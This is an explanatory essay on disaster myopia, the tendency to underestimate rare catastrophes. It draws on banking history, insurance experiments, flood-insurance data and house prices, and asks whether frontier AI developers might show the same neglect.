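# Disaster myopia: why firms neglect rare catastrophes, and whether AI developers do

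## What is disaster myopia, and how could it be shown?

Disaster myopia is a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of rare, very large losses. Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring, professors at the Wharton School, developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why international banks had exposed themselves to losses that could ruin them. They drew on psychological research into how people judge floods, earthquakes and other hazards. The idea may also apply to frontier AI developers. These companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they have had serious incidents but no catastrophe.

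The idea is relevant to a common argument about dangerous industries, that a firm's owners and managers have every reason to prevent a catastrophe because it would ruin the firm. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has made a mild version of this argument. It said that safe products are generally in a company's economic interest, since nobody would pay much for a car without working brakes, but that competition can push firms to rush. Alan Greenspan, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, had relied on a stronger version. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, he told Congress that he had "made a mistake" in presuming that self-interest made banks the best protectors of their own shareholders, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *What the oracle didn't see*.

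The argument works only if the firm perceives the danger, a premise that usually goes unstated. Its role is easy to see in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two AI firms each choose how fast to develop and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. The chance of reaching time t without a disaster is exp(−∫λ ds), where the hazard rate λ depends on how far the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what is safe. If the managers believe λ is zero, the exponent is zero and survival looks certain to them at every date. Neither firm then has a reason to slow down, because development has no direct cost in the model and raises the developer's profit.

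Firms that see the danger may still race to build AI of human level or beyond. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have modelled such a race, and their model appears in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The model contains no misperception, yet firms may keep racing even when the expected value of success is negative, because a firm that stays out still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes it.

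### The hypothesis of 1986

Disaster myopia is the tendency to underestimate the probability of shocks. Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, use "shock" for an event that happens very rarely and can do very large damage, such as default by a whole category of borrowers or a run by depositors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) distinguishes disaster myopia from optimism. Optimists get the average probability of a loss right but believe their own is lower, whereas myopic people get the average itself wrong. For example, a banker who thinks crises are common but expects his bank to survive one is an optimist.

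Guttentag and Herring start from a distinction between risk and uncertainty, which they trace to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. Under pure risk, people know the probability of an event with complete confidence, as they do for a fair coin. Under pure uncertainty, they know nothing about it. Most events lie somewhere between, depending on how well people understand the causes and how often the event happens compared with how often the causes change. If a plain floods once in twenty-five years on average, and the land and climate stay much the same, a record of several hundred years gives a good estimate of the probability, so even a rare flood comes close to pure risk. In an economy, by contrast, the lenders, the borrowers and the rules have all changed by the time of the next debt crisis, so the old record is little help in estimating the new probability.

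Economists usually expect experience to correct mistaken beliefs. A lender who misjudges car loans loses money within a year or two, and either learns or goes out of business. But a lender who ignores the risk of a rare shock may survive for decades, and may take customers from more careful rivals in the meantime.

Guttentag and Herring propose that managers use two rules of thumb when the record is no guide. The first is the availability heuristic, taken from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, by which people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples of it come to mind. This works fairly well for frequent events. For rare ones, the answer depends heavily on how long ago the last example was, so the subjective probability (the probability that the manager attaches to the event, accurate or not) declines through a quiet period. The second is the threshold heuristic,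 by which managers treat the probability as zero once it falls below some low level. Guttentag and Herring derive this rule from Herbert Simon's work on attention as a scarce resource.

Herring's 2017 conference discussion, *Countercyclical Provisions, a Partial Answer to Disaster Myopia*, shows the two steps in a graph. Invented numbers can illustrate the same steps. Suppose a shock would cost a bank $1 billion and its true probability is a constant 2% a year. A prudent bank would then set aside about $20 million a year. Right after a shock, the managers estimate the probability at 8%. Their estimate halves with every ten years without a shock, and they ignore any probability below 1.5%.

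| Years since the last shock | True annual probability | Managers' estimate | Probability they act on | Set aside that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 8% | 8% | $80 million |
| 10 | 2% | 4% | 4% | $40 million |
| 20 | 2% | 2% | 2% | $20 million |
| 30 | 2% | 1% | 0 | nothing |

The estimate falls below the cut-off in about the twenty-fourth year. At a true probability of 2%, the chance of twenty-four years without a shock is about 62%, so most banks of this kind would eventually set nothing aside. The chance of a shock over any ten years after that is still about 18%. Herring stresses that managers in this position accept larger exposures because they believe the danger has shrunk. They have not decided to take more risk. The first row matters too, because the hypothesis implies excessive fear just after a shock as well as complacency long after one.

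Guttentag and Herring note in a footnote that a rational person who does not know the true probability will also lower their estimate as quiet years go by. Suppose someone's initial belief is equivalent to having seen one shock in fifty years, which gives an estimate of 2%. After fifty more years without a shock, the estimate falls to one in a hundred, or 1%. Guttentag and Herring add that such an estimate eventually reaches zero, though in this simple version it only approaches zero. A falling estimate therefore does not by itself show bias. The error is to lower the estimate faster than the evidence justifies, or to treat any probability below some cut-off as zero.

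### Estimate, attention and action

A firm can neglect a catastrophe in three ways. It can underestimate the probability. It can have a sound estimate but pay the matter no attention, so that nobody works out what to do. Or it can estimate well, study the problem thoroughly, and then decline to act because acting would cost money or cause delay. Only underestimating the probability is disaster myopia in the strict sense. The threshold heuristic is hard to classify as either underestimation or inattention, because the managers in the table would presumably answer "1%" if asked in year thirty, yet they plan as though the probability were zero.

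People can neglect a rare event even when they know exactly how likely it is. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2014) models people who know the probabilities but can process only a limited amount of information. They must divide that capacity between working out what to do in normal times and what to do in the rare event. If they give some thought to both, the best division makes the probability of each situation, multiplied by the expected loss from acting badly in it, equal. So if the rare event is a thousand times less likely than normal times, the expected loss from being unprepared when it happens is a thousand times larger than the expected loss from acting badly in normal times.

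These people give the rare event no thought at all once it is 2^(2κ) times less likely than normal times, where κ is their capacity in bits and the stakes are equal in both situations. For three bits that is a factor of 64. This resembles the threshold heuristic, but it follows from a sensible use of scarce time. Larger stakes have the opposite effect. If a mistake in an event that rare does 64 times as much damage, people split their attention evenly again. So scarce attention gives people no good reason to ignore a hazard whose damage makes up for its rarity, unless somebody else would bear part of the damage, as happens under limited liability (the rule that owners cannot lose more than they invested).

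Their main illustration is the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. After an earthquake and tsunami cut the power, the staff had to vent a reactor and found that the emergency manual had no instructions for doing so without electricity. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt call such people "consciously unprepared" in the published version, *Lack of preparation for rare events* (2018). That description fits Fukushima, but the manual would have had the same gap if the plant's managers had thought a total loss of power impossible.

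Herring's later article *Banking Disasters*, on the American bank failures of the 1980s, offers two possible reasons why banks grow vulnerable before a shock. Managers may underestimate its probability, or they may judge it correctly and accept the exposure anyway because they expect to profit. A supervisor can measure a bank's exposure and confront its directors with the figure, which may be enough if the exposure came from inattention. If the bank chose its exposure deliberately, Herring thinks this method may be wholly inadequate. It may even encourage banks to take comfort from being no more exposed than their peers.

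### The problem of proof

Guttentag and Herring acknowledge that nobody can demonstrate, in advance or afterwards, that a bank is excessively exposed to a shock of unknown probability. Disaster myopia is even harder to establish, because it is only one possible cause of excessive exposure.

The second half of this concession is surprising, but a crash is only weak evidence that the lenders were wrong. Improbable things do happen, and a single shock carries little information about how probable it was. Suppose one analyst puts the annual probability of a shock at 1% and another puts it at 5%. The probability of at least one shock in forty years is then about 33% on the first estimate and about 87% on the second. Seeing at least one in that time favors the second estimate by less than three to one, which will not settle the matter between people who began far apart. Counting failed banks does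 not help much either, because thirty failures in the same crisis are closer to one observation than to thirty.

Bank supervisors face the same difficulty before a shock occurs. They can point to bad loans in a weak bank, but they find it hard to object to a healthy, profitable bank's exposure to a shock that reasonable people might consider remote.

Guttentag and Herring look for symptoms of disaster myopia rather than proof, much as doctors recognized many diseases before they could identify the cause. They single out missing information as a symptom, because managers who have never measured how much their firm would lose in a shock have probably not thought about how likely one is. In the 1970s, for example, banks routinely lent to countries without adequate figures for those countries' foreign debts. Missing information is good evidence that managers neglected a risk, but weaker evidence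 that they misjudged its probability. As Guttentag and Herring note, managers also have little reason to pay for information if they expect a government rescue, think they will have changed jobs before the shock, or believe they can get out quickly.

If firms' estimates of a danger fell while the danger rose, that would be stronger evidence of disaster myopia, since rational learning from a quiet period cannot easily explain it. Guttentag and Herring cite work by the economist Sebastian Edwards, who inferred default probabilities from the interest rates that banks charged and found that these probabilities fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay between 1976 and 1980. The argument also needs independent evidence that the danger was rising, but Guttentag and Herring say only that this seems likely. Interest rates are also an imperfect measure of what lenders believed, because lenders who saw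 the danger clearly might have charged the same low rates because their competitors did.

Warnings published before a crisis help guard against hindsight bias. In May 1980, more than two years before the debt crisis broke, Guttentag and Herring wrote that the probability of a credit shock appeared to have risen, citing the weakening finances of several debtor countries and the concentration of loans to them in a few large banks. Their warning shows that the relevant facts were available, but not that the bankers who read them differently were biased. Guttentag debated the question in print with a Citibank economist in 1981, and people can disagree about a risk without either side being biased.

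How managers respond to bad news is another clue. Managers who have sources of information and a habit of inquiry should change their minds fairly readily, while those who have neglected the question may dismiss evidence that reflects badly on their past decisions. Guttentag and Herring think that bankers did this just before August 1982, when they kept lending to countries that were visibly in trouble. But they caution that people also defend well-founded decisions that go wrong.

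Any such test has to allow for reasonable neglect. Simon argued that managers who tried to list every possible disaster would never get anything done. In 2017, less than three years before COVID-19, Herring gave a meteor collision, nuclear war and a global pandemic as examples of events that decision-makers treat as having no chance of happening. Guttentag and Herring accept that no bank can prepare for nuclear war, and criticize only the neglect of hazards that a firm could avoid or soften. The feared event may also be less likely than it sounds. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which is about analyzing risks from frontier AI, considers scenarios of mass destruction that seem fairly probable to a naive observer but that closer study would give a probability near zero. A developer who ignored one of those scenarios would be acting reasonably, but might look from outside just like a myopic developer.

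The clearest evidence therefore comes from settings where the probability is known, or nearly so. Experimenters can set it themselves, and for some natural hazards a long record under stable conditions gives a close approximation. Researchers can then measure how wrong an estimate is. Applying the results to a bank or an AI developer requires a further inference, because their managers work in teams, have far more at stake, and face shocks that have no such record.

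## Do people ignore small probabilities or exaggerate them?

Psychologists have found evidence of both. Prospect theory, the best-known theory of how people choose between risks, holds that they give unlikely outcomes too much weight, whereas disaster myopia implies that they give them too little. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised prospect theory and also proposed the availability heuristic, which Guttentag and Herring used to explain disaster myopia.

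### The weight of a stated probability

A person who maximizes expected value multiplies each possible outcome by its probability. In prospect theory, people multiply the value they place on the outcome by a "decision weight" instead. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used this formula for the weight of a loss that has probability p:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

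If δ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. Their median estimate of δ for losses was 0.69. At that value, a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of about 0.0084, more than eight times the probability, while a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of only about 0.45.

This would make people buy a lot of protection. Someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $1,000, but on these estimates would pay up to about $4,400 for full insurance. (The figure is less than eight times the expected loss because, in the theory, the pain of a loss grows more slowly than its size.)

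Decision weights are distinct from beliefs. A person who overweights a one-in-a-thousand loss would still, if asked, give its probability as one in a thousand. Overweighting therefore does not show that people overestimate rare losses. It contradicts the threshold heuristic, but it does not directly contradict disaster myopia in the strict sense.

The evidence behind the formula is thin for very small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts. The students were paid a flat fee, so nobody lost any money. The median student found a 1% chance of losing $400 about as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the expected loss was only $4. But 1% was the lowest probability they tested, and they described the fit as reasonably good only between 5% and 95%. The figure for one in a thousand is therefore an extrapolation, and they warned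 that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether.

The formula allows only for overweighting. The weight is about four times the probability at 1%, eight times at one in a thousand and seventeen times at one in ten thousand, and the ratio grows without limit as the probability falls. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009), in *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, show that the usual weighting functions imply that people would insure fully against any sufficiently unlikely loss, even at an unfair price and with a fixed cost on top. People do not do this. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami conclude that people overweight low probabilities but ignore extremely low ones, and that the standard functions capture only the overweighting.

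### What people pay for insurance

Insurance experiments are a natural way to test whether people ignore or exaggerate small probabilities, because the experimenter can make a loss rarer and larger while keeping the expected loss constant. Economic theory predicts that risk-averse people will care most about insuring against the rare, large loss.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found the opposite in 1977. In one of their experiments, people imagined drawing a ball from each of six urns. In the first urn, one ball in a thousand was blue, and drawing it meant losing 1,000 points. In the last, a quarter of the balls were blue, and drawing one meant losing 4 points. The insurance premium was always one point, equal to the expected loss, and people preferred to insure against the likely, small losses.

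The stakes in the urn game were imaginary, so the team also built a farming game, described in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977). Players spent five hours choosing crops, fertilizers and insurance, and their pay depended on their results. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, while 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980. Both premiums were $500, slightly above the expected loss.

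These figures seem to support the threshold heuristic, and participants said they were disinclined to worry about unlikely hazards. But they also treated insurance as an investment, which pays off more often if the loss is likely. Somebody who buys insurance for that reason may understand the probabilities well. Another possible complication is that the largest loss in the farming game would have cost the player the farm. If the farm was worth less than $247,500, an uninsured player could not have lost the full amount.

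Later experimenters had trouble reproducing the result. Theil, in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, gave 118 students in Vienna a similar set of risks, but stated the losses in money and the probabilities as the average number of losses per thousand. The preference reversed:

| Probability of loss | Insured in the farming game (Slovic and colleagues) | Insured in Vienna, at a fair premium (Theil) |
|---|---|---|
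| 0.1% | not tested | 60% |
| 0.2% | 33% | not tested |
| 0.5% | not tested | 59% |
| 1% | 45% | 57% |
| 5% | 52% | 42% |
| 10% | 49% | 37% |
| 25% | 73% | 28% |

Theil concludes that the 1977 pattern was an artefact of using urns and points. His statistical support for this is weaker than it looks, because he compared four groups from three studies. Only the original group played for points, and only his own group saw losses per thousand, so any other difference between the studies would look like an effect of the format. Still, if changing the wording or the participants can reverse the result, it cannot show that people have a stable tendency to ignore rare losses.

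An experiment with real money also found the reversed pattern. Economists had students take a quiz, in which nearly all of them earned $60, and then put those earnings at risk. The students decided whether to insure in each of 18 gambles, one of which counted. With the expected loss and the relative price of insurance held constant, they insured more often against the less likely losses. If households fail to insure against catastrophes, then, the low probability may not be the main reason.

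All these figures are averages, which can hide a split between people who ignore a small risk and people who exaggerate it. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the bids formed two clusters, with some people bidding nothing and others bidding far more than the expected loss. With a $40 loss, the two clusters appeared again and persisted through 50 rounds.

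The average bid for insurance can be misleading. Suppose people bid for insurance against a 1% chance of losing $40, an expected loss of 40 cents. If half of them bid nothing and the other half bid $1.60, the average bid is 80 cents, twice the expected loss. An economist who saw only the average would conclude that people exaggerate the risk, even though half of them ignored it.

The split persists when much more money is at stake. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012) reports an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities. Many participants would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. The experimenters gave some participants exact probabilities and others only ambiguous ones. Fewer people refused to pay when the probabilities were ambiguous, and the rest offered more. That fits ambiguity aversion, the dislike of risks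 whose probabilities are unknown. It also counts against the view that managers neglect shocks simply because nobody knows how probable they are.

In the ambiguous condition, a thousandfold increase in the probability of loss had almost no effect on what participants would pay. Their willingness to pay depended far more on how much they worried than on how likely they thought the loss was. People who respond to small probabilities in this way are, roughly, either worried or not worried. If so, some people do treat small risks as zero, as the threshold heuristic holds, but they probably don't share a common cut-off. Ozdemir and Morone (2012), in *Black Swan Protection*, looked for a specific threshold in another insurance experiment and did not find one.

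### Learning from outcomes

In most of these experiments, the researchers told participants the probability. Bankers and homeowners rarely know it and mostly see outcomes. Psychologists call choices based only on observed outcomes "decisions from experience."

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared the two situations directly in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Some students read a description of two options, for example a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Others saw two unlabeled buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it produced before making one choice that counted. The risk was the same, but 64% of those who read the description took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had pressed the buttons.

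Much of the difference arises because small samples often contain no rare events. The students typically pressed the two buttons about fifteen times, or seven or eight times each. The chance of seeing no 10% event in seven draws is 0.9^7, or about 48%, so roughly half of them would never have seen the large loss. Rarer events are often missed even in much longer samples. The chance of seeing no 1% event in 50 trials is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

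Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening in each trial. A large number of people each watch 50 trials and take the observed frequency as their estimate. About 60% of them never see the event and conclude that its probability is zero. Another 31% see it once and estimate 2%, and the remaining 9% estimate 4% or more. The average estimate is correct, but most people underestimate the risk, and their only mistake is trusting a small sample. Watching 150 trials helps only a little. The event then happens 1.5 times on average, but about 56% of people see it once or not at all and so still underestimate the risk.

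Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*. They confirmed that the gap exists and that small samples are its largest cause. The gap remained even when sampling error was close to zero, so people may also weigh outcomes they have seen differently from probabilities they have read. It was larger when one of the options was safe.

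Few American drivers wore seat belts in the 1970s, when Slovic and colleagues estimated that about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident. On nearly every trip, therefore, wearing a belt seemed a waste of effort and leaving it off did no harm. They argue that drivers learn to go without a belt because they are repeatedly rewarded for it. They also found that students were more willing to wear belts after seeing the risk over a lifetime of driving.

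In *Rare Disaster Information Can Increase Risk-Taking*, Newell, Rakow and colleagues (2016) found that reports of other people's disasters can lead people to take more risk, rather than making up for their own small sample of experience. Participants chose repeatedly between safer and more disaster-prone places in a simulated world, over several hundred rounds. Those who also received reports of what had happened in the places they had not chosen took more risk, even when the risky places were clearly worse in the long run. A likely reason is that a full report on a dangerous place consists mostly of rounds in which nothing happened. News about disasters leaves out most of these uneventful periods, because journalists seldom report quiet years.

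*Dynamics in risk taking with a low-probability hazard* (Royal, 2017) offers some evidence that people do not simply forget rare events or overreact to the latest outcome. At the start of each period, participants could buy insurance against a loss of income whose probability they did not know. They insured less often when they faced the same risk over many periods, as disaster myopia predicts. But they gave each outcome about the weight that rational Bayesian learning requires, and recent outcomes got no extra weight. So a quiet period can make people less cautious even without the availability heuristic, as Guttentag and Herring's footnote on rational learners implies.

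Emotion has a clearer effect after a loss. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, the experimenters told people the probability of a hurricane and that it would not change between periods. About 63% behaved in ways consistent with standard economic theory. But a sizeable number of uninsured people suffered a loss, said they were unhappy to have been uninsured, and then bought insurance, although they had learned nothing new about the risk. Many households likewise buy insurance after a real flood.

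### Evidence of overestimation

When asked how likely a rare disaster is, people often give figures that are far too high. If disaster myopia were a general human failing, their figures should be too low.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how many Americans die each year from various causes. People overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) adds that the most overestimated causes were dramatic ones, such as fires, homicides and natural disasters. People judged that accidents killed as many people as diseases, but diseases killed about fifteen times as many.

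This is the availability heuristic, but here it produces too much fear instead of too little. The reason may be that homicides, though rare for any one person, happen many times a week in a large country and are common in the news, so examples always come to mind easily. Decades may pass without a wave of sovereign defaults or a nationwide run on banks, so nobody has a recent example to recall. We can therefore learn little from the study of lethal events about how people judge shocks after a long quiet period.

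emlyon's *How perceptions of macroeconomic disaster frequency influence our financial decisions* describes a survey of 590 laypeople and 346 finance experts in France, which Camille Cornand, Brice Corgnet and Pauline Gandré ran in 2023 and 2024. They asked how often a country's output had fallen by more than 10%, in a record covering 42 countries since 1870. The true figure was 3% a year, but laypeople's average estimate was 21.8% and experts' was 15%. People who overestimated the figure invested too little in a risky asset that would lose money in a disaster. When the researchers revealed how many disasters had occurred in a sample of the record, both groups lowered their estimates and invested more.

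Stock-market investors show the same tendency to exaggerate. *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2016) analyzed 26 years of American surveys that asked how likely a crash like those of October 1929 and October 1987 was in the next six months. The average answer was about 19%. Two such crashes in roughly a century suggest a six-month chance nearer 1%.

These results are a serious objection to the claim that people, even financial experts, always underestimate rare disasters. But I would not take the size of the error literally. A guess about a 3% event can be too high by up to 97 points but too low by at most 3, so careless guesses raise the average even if many people guess low. An investor who expected a 19% chance of a crash every six months would also expect one about every two and a half years, which is hard to reconcile with holding shares at all. And the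 French survey took place soon after COVID-19, when the disaster myopia hypothesis predicts excessive fear.

Changes in investors' estimates of crash risk fit the disaster myopia hypothesis better than the size of those estimates does. Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller found that investors gave higher probabilities of a crash after market falls and alarming press coverage, as the availability heuristic implies. Estimates can presumably fall in calm times and still be too high. Investors are myopic only if their estimates drop below the true probability, and the surveys provide little evidence that the average investor's estimate falls that low.

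The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another reason for overreaction in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in which people were much less sensitive to the odds of a painful electric shock than to the odds of losing money. The typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of a $20 fine, the typical participant would pay about $1 and $18.

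Despite its name, probability neglect is nearly the reverse of disaster myopia. Sunstein describes frightened people who ignore how unlikely a danger is, whereas a myopic banker ignores a danger because it seems unlikely. Sunstein's examples include people who refused to fly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and drove long distances instead, which was more dangerous per mile.

### When each pattern appears

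People are most likely to give a small risk too much weight when they are told its probability, that probability is around 1% or more, and they are considering the risk by itself. A frightening outcome or a recent example makes them give it even more weight. They are more likely to neglect a risk when they have only a short record of outcomes to go on, or when they have many other things to attend to. Below about 1%, the insurance experiments have conflicting results, and the most reliable finding is that some people ignore the risk while others pay a great deal to avoid it.

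Bank managers in a long quiet period face most of the conditions that lead people to neglect a small risk. Nobody can tell them the probability of a shock, few of them have seen one, and everyday business takes their attention away from a possible debt crisis. But ambiguity or a vivid account of a past crisis could make some of them more cautious. The experiments therefore give more reason to expect managers to disagree about the risk than to expect them all to be complacent.

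Competition could turn that disagreement into industry-wide neglect, since lenders who ignore the risk can take customers from those who charge for it. Most lending might then come from banks whose managers give the risk no thought, even if the average banker judges it correctly or exaggerates it.

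## How does concern change as the last disaster recedes?

Guttentag and Herring acknowledged that even a rational person's estimate of the risk declines through a quiet period. To distinguish rational learning from the availability heuristic, we need to know how far and how fast the estimate should fall.

### How a rational estimate falls

Statisticians often describe uncertainty about the yearly rate of a rare event with a gamma distribution. It has two parameters, a shape and a rate, which work like an imaginary record. A shape of 1 and a rate of 25 years is equivalent to having seen one disaster in 25 years, so the expected yearly rate is 1/25, or 4%. Each real disaster then adds one to the top of the fraction, and each year of observation adds one to the bottom. After D disasters in T years:

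expected yearly rate = (1 + D) / (25 + T)

After 50 years without a disaster, the estimate is 1/75, or about 1.3%. If one occurs the next year, the estimate rises to 2/76, or about 2.6%.

The estimate falls more slowly as the quiet period lengthens. It takes 25 quiet years to drop from 4% to 2%, another 50 to reach 1%, and another 100 to reach 0.5%. An estimate that keeps halving every ten years, like that of the bank managers in the first section, falls too fast to be the result of this kind of learning.

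A disaster should also have a lasting effect. After the disaster in year 51, the estimate would take another 74 quiet years to fall back to 1.3%. A rational person may react strongly to the first disaster in living memory and hardly at all to the eleventh, because the size of the jump depends on how much they have already seen. Someone whose record is equivalent to ten disasters in 250 years also starts at 4%, but one more disaster raises that estimate only to 11/251, or about 4.4%.

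### Buying insurance after a disaster

For *Disaster Insurance Protection* (1978), Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues surveyed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas of 13 American states and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California. They chose the sample so that about half had insurance against the hazard. People who had suffered heavy losses were more likely to have it. In the flood areas, 48% of those with no past damage had insurance, compared with 83% of those who had lost more than $10,000. In the earthquake areas, the figures were 46% for no damage and 58% for losses over $2,500, but only 38% for losses of $500 or less. The policies had deductibles, so people with small losses may have learned that insurance would have paid them nothing.

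Many residents of three New Jersey towns bought flood insurance soon after the towns flooded in early August 1973. Residents bought 783 policies that year, 508 of them in August and September.

These figures do not prove that anyone overreacted. A homeowner whose house floods learns about that house as well as about floods in general. Some buyers also had no choice, because the federal government could require flood insurance as a condition of a disaster loan. In the flood survey, a lender or the government had required 136 of the 1,103 insured homeowners to buy it.

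In the same survey, people who had lived longer in a neighborhood were less likely to have insurance, other things being equal. In the most dangerous coastal areas and in earthquake-prone areas, newcomers were more likely than long-term residents to call the hazard a serious problem, but near rivers the long-term residents were more worried. Kunreuther and colleagues could not explain the difference. Perhaps rivers flood often enough that long-term residents have seen a few floods, while those on the coast or near a fault usually haven't experienced a disaster.

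In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) compared the number of flood insurance policies per person before and after floods that the president declared disasters, across nearly the whole United States from 1990 to 2007. The number showed no trend before a flood, rose by 8% in the year of the flood, and stood 9% above its old level a year later. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Price cannot explain these changes, because the federal government sets it and does not raise it for people who have had a flood. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014) found a similar temporary rise in 153 counties of Georgia between 1978 and 2010.

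A town with 1,000 policies before a flood would have only about 1,090 at the peak, so most uninsured people stayed uninsured even just after the flood.

People who had only seen the flood on television also reacted. In places that shared a television market with a flooded community but stayed dry, the number of flood insurance policies rose by about a third as much as in the flooded community. The increase did not depend on how close these places were to water or whether their flood history resembled the flooded county's. A careful learner would pay more attention to floods in similar places, so this result favors the availability heuristic, under which any vivid example can raise concern.

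The simple benchmark of an equal chance every year does not fit earthquakes. A large earthquake relieves the stress on a fault, so another on that fault may be less likely for a while. About 40% of the Californians in the 1974 interviews described earthquakes this way, while over two-thirds of people in flood areas thought floods came at random. If so, a homeowner near a single fault should worry more as the quiet period lengthens. Californians seem to have done the opposite. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events* reports that demand for earthquake insurance increased significantly after the Northridge earthquake of 1994, the state's last severe one, but that relatively few homeowners have it now.

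### How long households keep their policies

The number of flood insurance policies can fall because people cancel, or because they move away and the next owners never buy one. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) tracked individual policies from 2001 to 2009. Of the 841,000 new policies issued in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, 49% after two and 20% after eight. For policies issued between 2001 and 2006, the median tenure was two to four years.

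Moving house explains only part of this. A policy ends when its holder moves, but the median American household had lived in its home for five to six years. Rational learning explains even less. Three quiet years would lower the estimate in the example above from 4% to about 3.6%, which gives little reason to cancel. Some families may have run short of money. Others may have seen insurance as an investment and dropped it when it paid nothing.

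Hurricane Katrina and the other storms of 2005 temporarily increased the number of people buying insurance, and the number of policies in force grew by 14.3% in 2006, compared with at most 4% in other years. About 48% of the policies bought in 2006 were still in force three years later, a lower share than for policies from 2003 to 2005 but a higher share than for those from 2001 and 2002. Buyers in general gave up their insurance quickly, and those who bought after the storms did not do so unusually fast.

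People who made a small flood insurance claim in their first year kept their policies longer than people who made none, but those who claimed over 75% of their policy's limit kept theirs for less time. Many of them may have abandoned a ruined house. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues also suggest the gambler's fallacy as an explanation, meaning the belief that a flood is less likely because one has just happened. Kunreuther's team had heard of a homeowner in Pennsylvania who reasoned this way and let his insurance lapse after two floods in two years.

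Resources' *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* is more encouraging, reporting that close to 30% of the policies on single-family homes in 2012 were more than six years old. The two findings are compatible because long-lasting policies make up a much larger share of existing policies than of new purchases. Suppose 100 people buy insurance every year, of whom 80 keep it for two years and 20 for twenty. At any time, the first group will hold 160 policies and the second 400, so most policies will belong to people who stay even though most buyers soon quit.

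In the same analysis, long-held policies were more common in high-risk zones, where homeowners with federally backed mortgages must have insurance. The analysis could not separate the effect of this rule from the effect of the danger. Among the new policies that Michel-Kerjan and colleagues tracked, those in high-risk zones lasted no longer than the rest, although the mortgage rule should have made them last longer. This suggests that the level of danger had little influence on how long people stayed insured.

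### The flood discount in house prices

House prices are another measure of concern. If buyers take flood risk seriously, a house on a flood plain should sell for less than a similar house on higher ground, and the discount should rise and fall with their estimates of the risk.

Beltrán, Maddison and Elliott (2018), in *Is Flood Risk Capitalised into Property Values?*, pooled 364 estimates of flood risk's effect on property prices from 37 works. The estimates ranged from a 75.5% discount to a 61% premium, partly because people pay more to live near water. For inland areas with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, their preferred figure was a 4.6% discount. They found it especially important to allow for the time since the last flood. Researchers tend to study recently flooded places, so a simple average of their results may exaggerate how much buyers care about flood risk in ordinary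 times.

Some of the largest changes in home prices followed long quiet periods. *Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does* (Bellaver, Costantini and colleagues, 2025) summarizes work by Bin and Landry on North Carolina, where no major hurricane had struck since 1954. Hurricanes in 1996 and 1999 lowered the prices of homes at risk by 5.7% and 8.8%. In New York City, flood risk had little influence on prices before Hurricane Sandy, but in the years afterward, undamaged homes in flood zones sold for up to 8% less than homes in safer areas.

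A flooded house sells for less because it needs repairs, and its price recovers once the owner has made them. A researcher who mixes damaged and undamaged houses will therefore see a discount that appears and then fades, even if nobody's beliefs about flood risk have changed. Beltrán and colleagues cite one study in which damage explained most of the fall in prices, and other homes on the flood plain showed no significant change.

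Concern can fade very quickly. B2B News' *Home buyers forget fast, but flood risk is getting harder to ignore* (2026) reports research by the property-data firm Cotality on Dunedin, New Zealand. Homes in and near the flooded areas sold at a discount of about 15%, which disappeared after roughly 18 months. In Australia, an analysis in InDaily Queensland's *Flood risk already raining on home prices* (2025) disputes the idea that prices soon bounce back. It estimates that a standard three-bedroom house at risk of flooding is worth about A$75,500 less than a comparable safe one. Both could be right, since a flood can lower prices temporarily on top of a permanent discount. Repairs may also explain part of the recovery in Dunedin.

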